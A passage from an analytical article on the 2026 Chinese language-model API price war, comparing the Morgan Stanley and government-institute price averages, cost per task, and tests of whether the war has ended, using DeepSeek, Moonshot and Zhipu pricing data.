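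On the day of that cut, Yicai ran an article by Liu under a headline saying that the price war was continuing. The article describes no price cuts by DeepSeek's rivals, so it is evidence that DeepSeek was still competing on price, but not that a price war was under way.

By late October, the press was again calling the price war over. ifeng Tech's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026) ("500 trillion tokens a day, and prices have nearly doubled") carried a page title announcing the war's end, based on a government institute's price average. On 2 November, TMTPost also concluded that the war was over, but it argued that companies had begun competing on what a customer pays to finish a task rather than on the price of a token. Its main evidence was that only one of the five Chinese launches in October came with a lower list price.

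The sources disagree partly because they are describing different price wars. The one in Goldman's note began in late April 2026 and had lasted just over two months. The one TMTPost described began in May 2024. Asia Business Daily included American companies, which were still cutting prices in the autumn.

### What the two averages measure

Morgan Stanley calculated that the average output price at eight companies rose 80%, from about 12.2 yuan ($1.79) per million tokens in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.9 yuan ($3.21) in the second quarter of 2026. The companies were ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

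The other average comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. It rose from 6.8 yuan ($1.00) in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan ($1.97) in 2026, according to ScienceNet's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026) ("Academy report: model prices recover markedly and token prices double"). The academy calls this price "normalised" because it converts each company's way of charging to a common basis. On that basis, typical foreign models released in 2026 averaged about 117.8 yuan ($17.27), almost nine times as much.

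| | Morgan Stanley | The academy |
|---|---|---|
| What it averages | Output prices at eight companies | Prices converted to a common basis |
| Starting figure | 12.2 yuan, January–March 2025 | 6.8 yuan, July–December 2025 |
| Latest figure | 21.9 yuan, April–June 2026 | 13.46 yuan, January–August 2026 |
| Days at DeepSeek's August prices | None | 15 |

Morgan Stanley's figures end in June, so DeepSeek's increase can't have affected them. The academy's figures run to the end of August, which includes the first 15 days of the new prices. But TMTPost explains that the academy uses the price of each model at its release. DeepSeek's increase would therefore affect the academy's figures only if the academy treated the official V4 models as new releases and used the prices that took effect on 17 August.

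Release prices also leave out later cuts. Xiaomi's reductions of up to 99% in May would not appear, because they applied to models already on sale. The V4-Pro preview would count at its launch output price of 24 yuan ($3.48), although customers were paying 6 yuan within days.

Neither average measures what customers pay. Goldman estimated that before the planned surcharge, V4-Pro cost an average of $0.17 per million tokens across all token types and V4-Flash $0.06, according to Wallstreetcn's longer article on the July note. V4-Pro's output price at the time was $0.87, about five times Goldman's estimate, because most of the tokens a customer buys are cheaper input tokens. An average of output prices also excludes cache-hit input, the item whose price DeepSeek changed most in both August and September.

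The timing of Morgan Stanley's average also weakens it as evidence that the price war was ending. The average reached 21.9 yuan in the same quarter that DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent and Xiaomi matched it, so it can be high even in the middle of a price war.

### How an average can rise while prices fall

Adding expensive new models can raise the average price even if every existing model becomes cheaper. Suppose a market has three models, A, B and C, and the price of each falls by a third. That same year, another company releases a much better model, D, at $3.00 per million tokens.

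| Model | Old price | Old share of tokens | New price | New share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.20 | 20% | $0.80 | 15% |
| B | $0.60 | 30% | $0.40 | 30% |
| C | $0.30 | 50% | $0.20 | 50% |
| D | | | $3.00 | 5% |
| Simple average | $0.70 | | $1.10 | |
| Average weighted by use | $0.57 | | $0.49 | |

The simple average rises by 57%, although nobody who stayed with the same model pays more. The average weighted by use falls by 14%, because few of the tokens come from D.

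TMTPost writes that in China in 2026, flagship models pulled up the academy's average price while cheap models stayed cheap or became cheaper. Some of the increase was real, since Zhipu's customers paid more after its three price rises, but the average doesn't separate such increases from the effect of new models.

One company can also shift the average considerably because it covers only eight. If Morgan Stanley counts each company's flagship once, K3's output price of 100 yuan would alone add more than 8 yuan ($1.20) to the third-quarter average. V4-Pro's increase from 6 to 27 yuan would add about 2.6 yuan ($0.38). The average will therefore probably rise, and most of the rise may be unrelated to DeepSeek.

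### Cost per task

The cost of a task is the total price of the tokens it uses, and each type of token has its own price. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. Wei Kai, who heads the academy's AI institute, told Song and Wen that some models with high prices use so few tokens that their cost per task is not necessarily high.

Artificial Analysis runs the same set of tasks on each model and records the average cost. The September version of V4.1-Flash generated about 89,000 tokens per task, 62% more than V4-Pro. Its price per output token was 70% lower than V4-Pro's off-peak price, but because it generated more tokens, the output for each task cost only about half as much (5 cents instead of 11).

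DeepSeek's October version cut the total cost of a task from $0.40 to $0.26, with no change in token prices. TMTPost reported this under the heading "bills halved", but the drop was 35%. It attributed the saving to shorter answers, but these probably can't explain all of it. At peak prices, 89,000 output tokens cost about 11 cents, while the total fell by 14 cents. If these figures describe the same test runs, the new version must also have used less input, perhaps by finishing in fewer steps.

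In October, Moonshot cut its token price by about a third with K3.1 Pro, but a task still cost about $2.11, almost the same as on K3, because the new model used more tokens. A list of price changes would show Moonshot's cut and no change at DeepSeek, even though only DeepSeek's customers paid noticeably less per task.

These figures are hard to compare over longer periods. In late July, Artificial Analysis put K3's cost at $0.86, but the October comparison implies about $2.10 for the same model at the same token prices. Artificial Analysis must have changed its tasks or its method of counting. The difference between V4-Flash's $0.03 in July and V4.1-Flash's $0.26 therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek had become nine times as expensive.

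Cost per task also varies with the software around the model. In *词元该如何定价？* (2026) ("How should tokens be priced?"), Wang Yuntao, the deputy chief engineer of Wei's institute, cited a media test in which different platforms ran the same model on a school arithmetic puzzle. Some used up to ten times as many tokens as others. Wang also complained that customers can't check how much of their input came from the cache. He wrote that some sellers have had a cache-hit rate of 90% and billed as if it were 10%.

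Companies' own claims about task costs deserve more caution than Artificial Analysis' results. StepFun said its new model did a task for an eighth of what it cost with Claude Opus 5, but StepFun chose the tasks and the comparison.

### Three tests of an ended price war

If a price war has ended, rivals should have stopped matching each other's cuts, prices should be above cost, and the gaps between rivals' prices should be fairly stable.

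#### Matching cuts

The best evidence for this test is the date and size of each price change. ByteDance took nine days to follow DeepSeek in May 2024, and Xiaomi took less than a week in May 2026. In June 2026, Tencent Cloud cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5%, according to China Tech Bite's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter article adapted from LatePost.

No Chinese rival is known to have matched DeepSeek's September cut by lowering the price of an existing model. Moonshot's lower price came 44 days later, on a new and much more expensive model. But companies can also compete by releasing cheap new models, as Zhipu and Alibaba did on 26 August, or by offering private discounts, and neither would appear in a record of list-price cuts.

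#### Prices above cost

DeepSeek's reported gross margin for January to July was 82.9%, although Goldman's July note described prices as having fallen so far that the industry made no gross profit or even a loss. Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that he priced the API to recover the cost of equipment within ten months, according to China Tech Bite. If the equipment lasts five years and is the only cost, it earns back six times its cost, which implies a gross margin of about 83%.

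DeepSeek was still selling well above its direct costs in October. TMTPost reported that DeepSeek's cluster could bring in $38 per processor per hour at off-peak prices. Renting a B300, one of Nvidia's fastest processors, cost $8.99 an hour. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's cluster may use other processors and would not always run at full capacity.

K3 looks much less profitable. An Nvidia distributor found that a server with eight B300s running K3 could process about 4 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens an hour. At the same rental price, a million of each would cost about $17.70 to process, slightly more than Moonshot's list price of $17.60. K3.1 Pro is the same size and sells for $11.88, so a company renting that server would lose money selling K3.1 Pro at that price. Moonshot probably pays less, since a large cluster is more efficient than one rented machine.

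This test can't show when the price war ended, because DeepSeek's prices were above its own costs even during the war, though they may have been below what a less efficient rival would have needed to charge. The result also depends on which costs are counted. Zhipu and MiniMax made small gross profits in the first half of the year, but the product head of a leading model company told China Entrepreneur that every model maker was losing money, and far more than before. Those losses include research costs, which gross profit excludes.

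#### Stable relative prices

The table shows the combined price of a million cache-miss input tokens and a million output tokens, converted at 6.82 yuan to the dollar. DeepSeek's prices are its peak rates from 17 August.

| Model | Early August | Late August | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.32 (9) | $5.28 (36) | $5.28 (36) |
| Zhipu's flagship | $5.28 (36) | $5.28 (36) | $5.28 (36) |
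| Moonshot's flagship | $17.60 (120) | $17.60 (120) | $11.88 (81) |
| DeepSeek's Flash model | $0.44 (3) | $1.76 (12) | $1.47 (10) |

Zhipu's flagship went from four times the price of V4-Pro to the same price in one day, and the two prices stayed equal into December. Moonshot's flagship went from 13 times V4-Pro's price to 3.3 times in August and 2.25 times in October. Among the cheaper models, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at off-peak rates and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash both cost 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output.

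Large changes in list prices stopped after August. DeepSeek's cost per task still fell by 35% in October, although its list prices stayed the same. Applying this test properly would require running the same tasks on the same models every month and using the prices customers paid after discounts.
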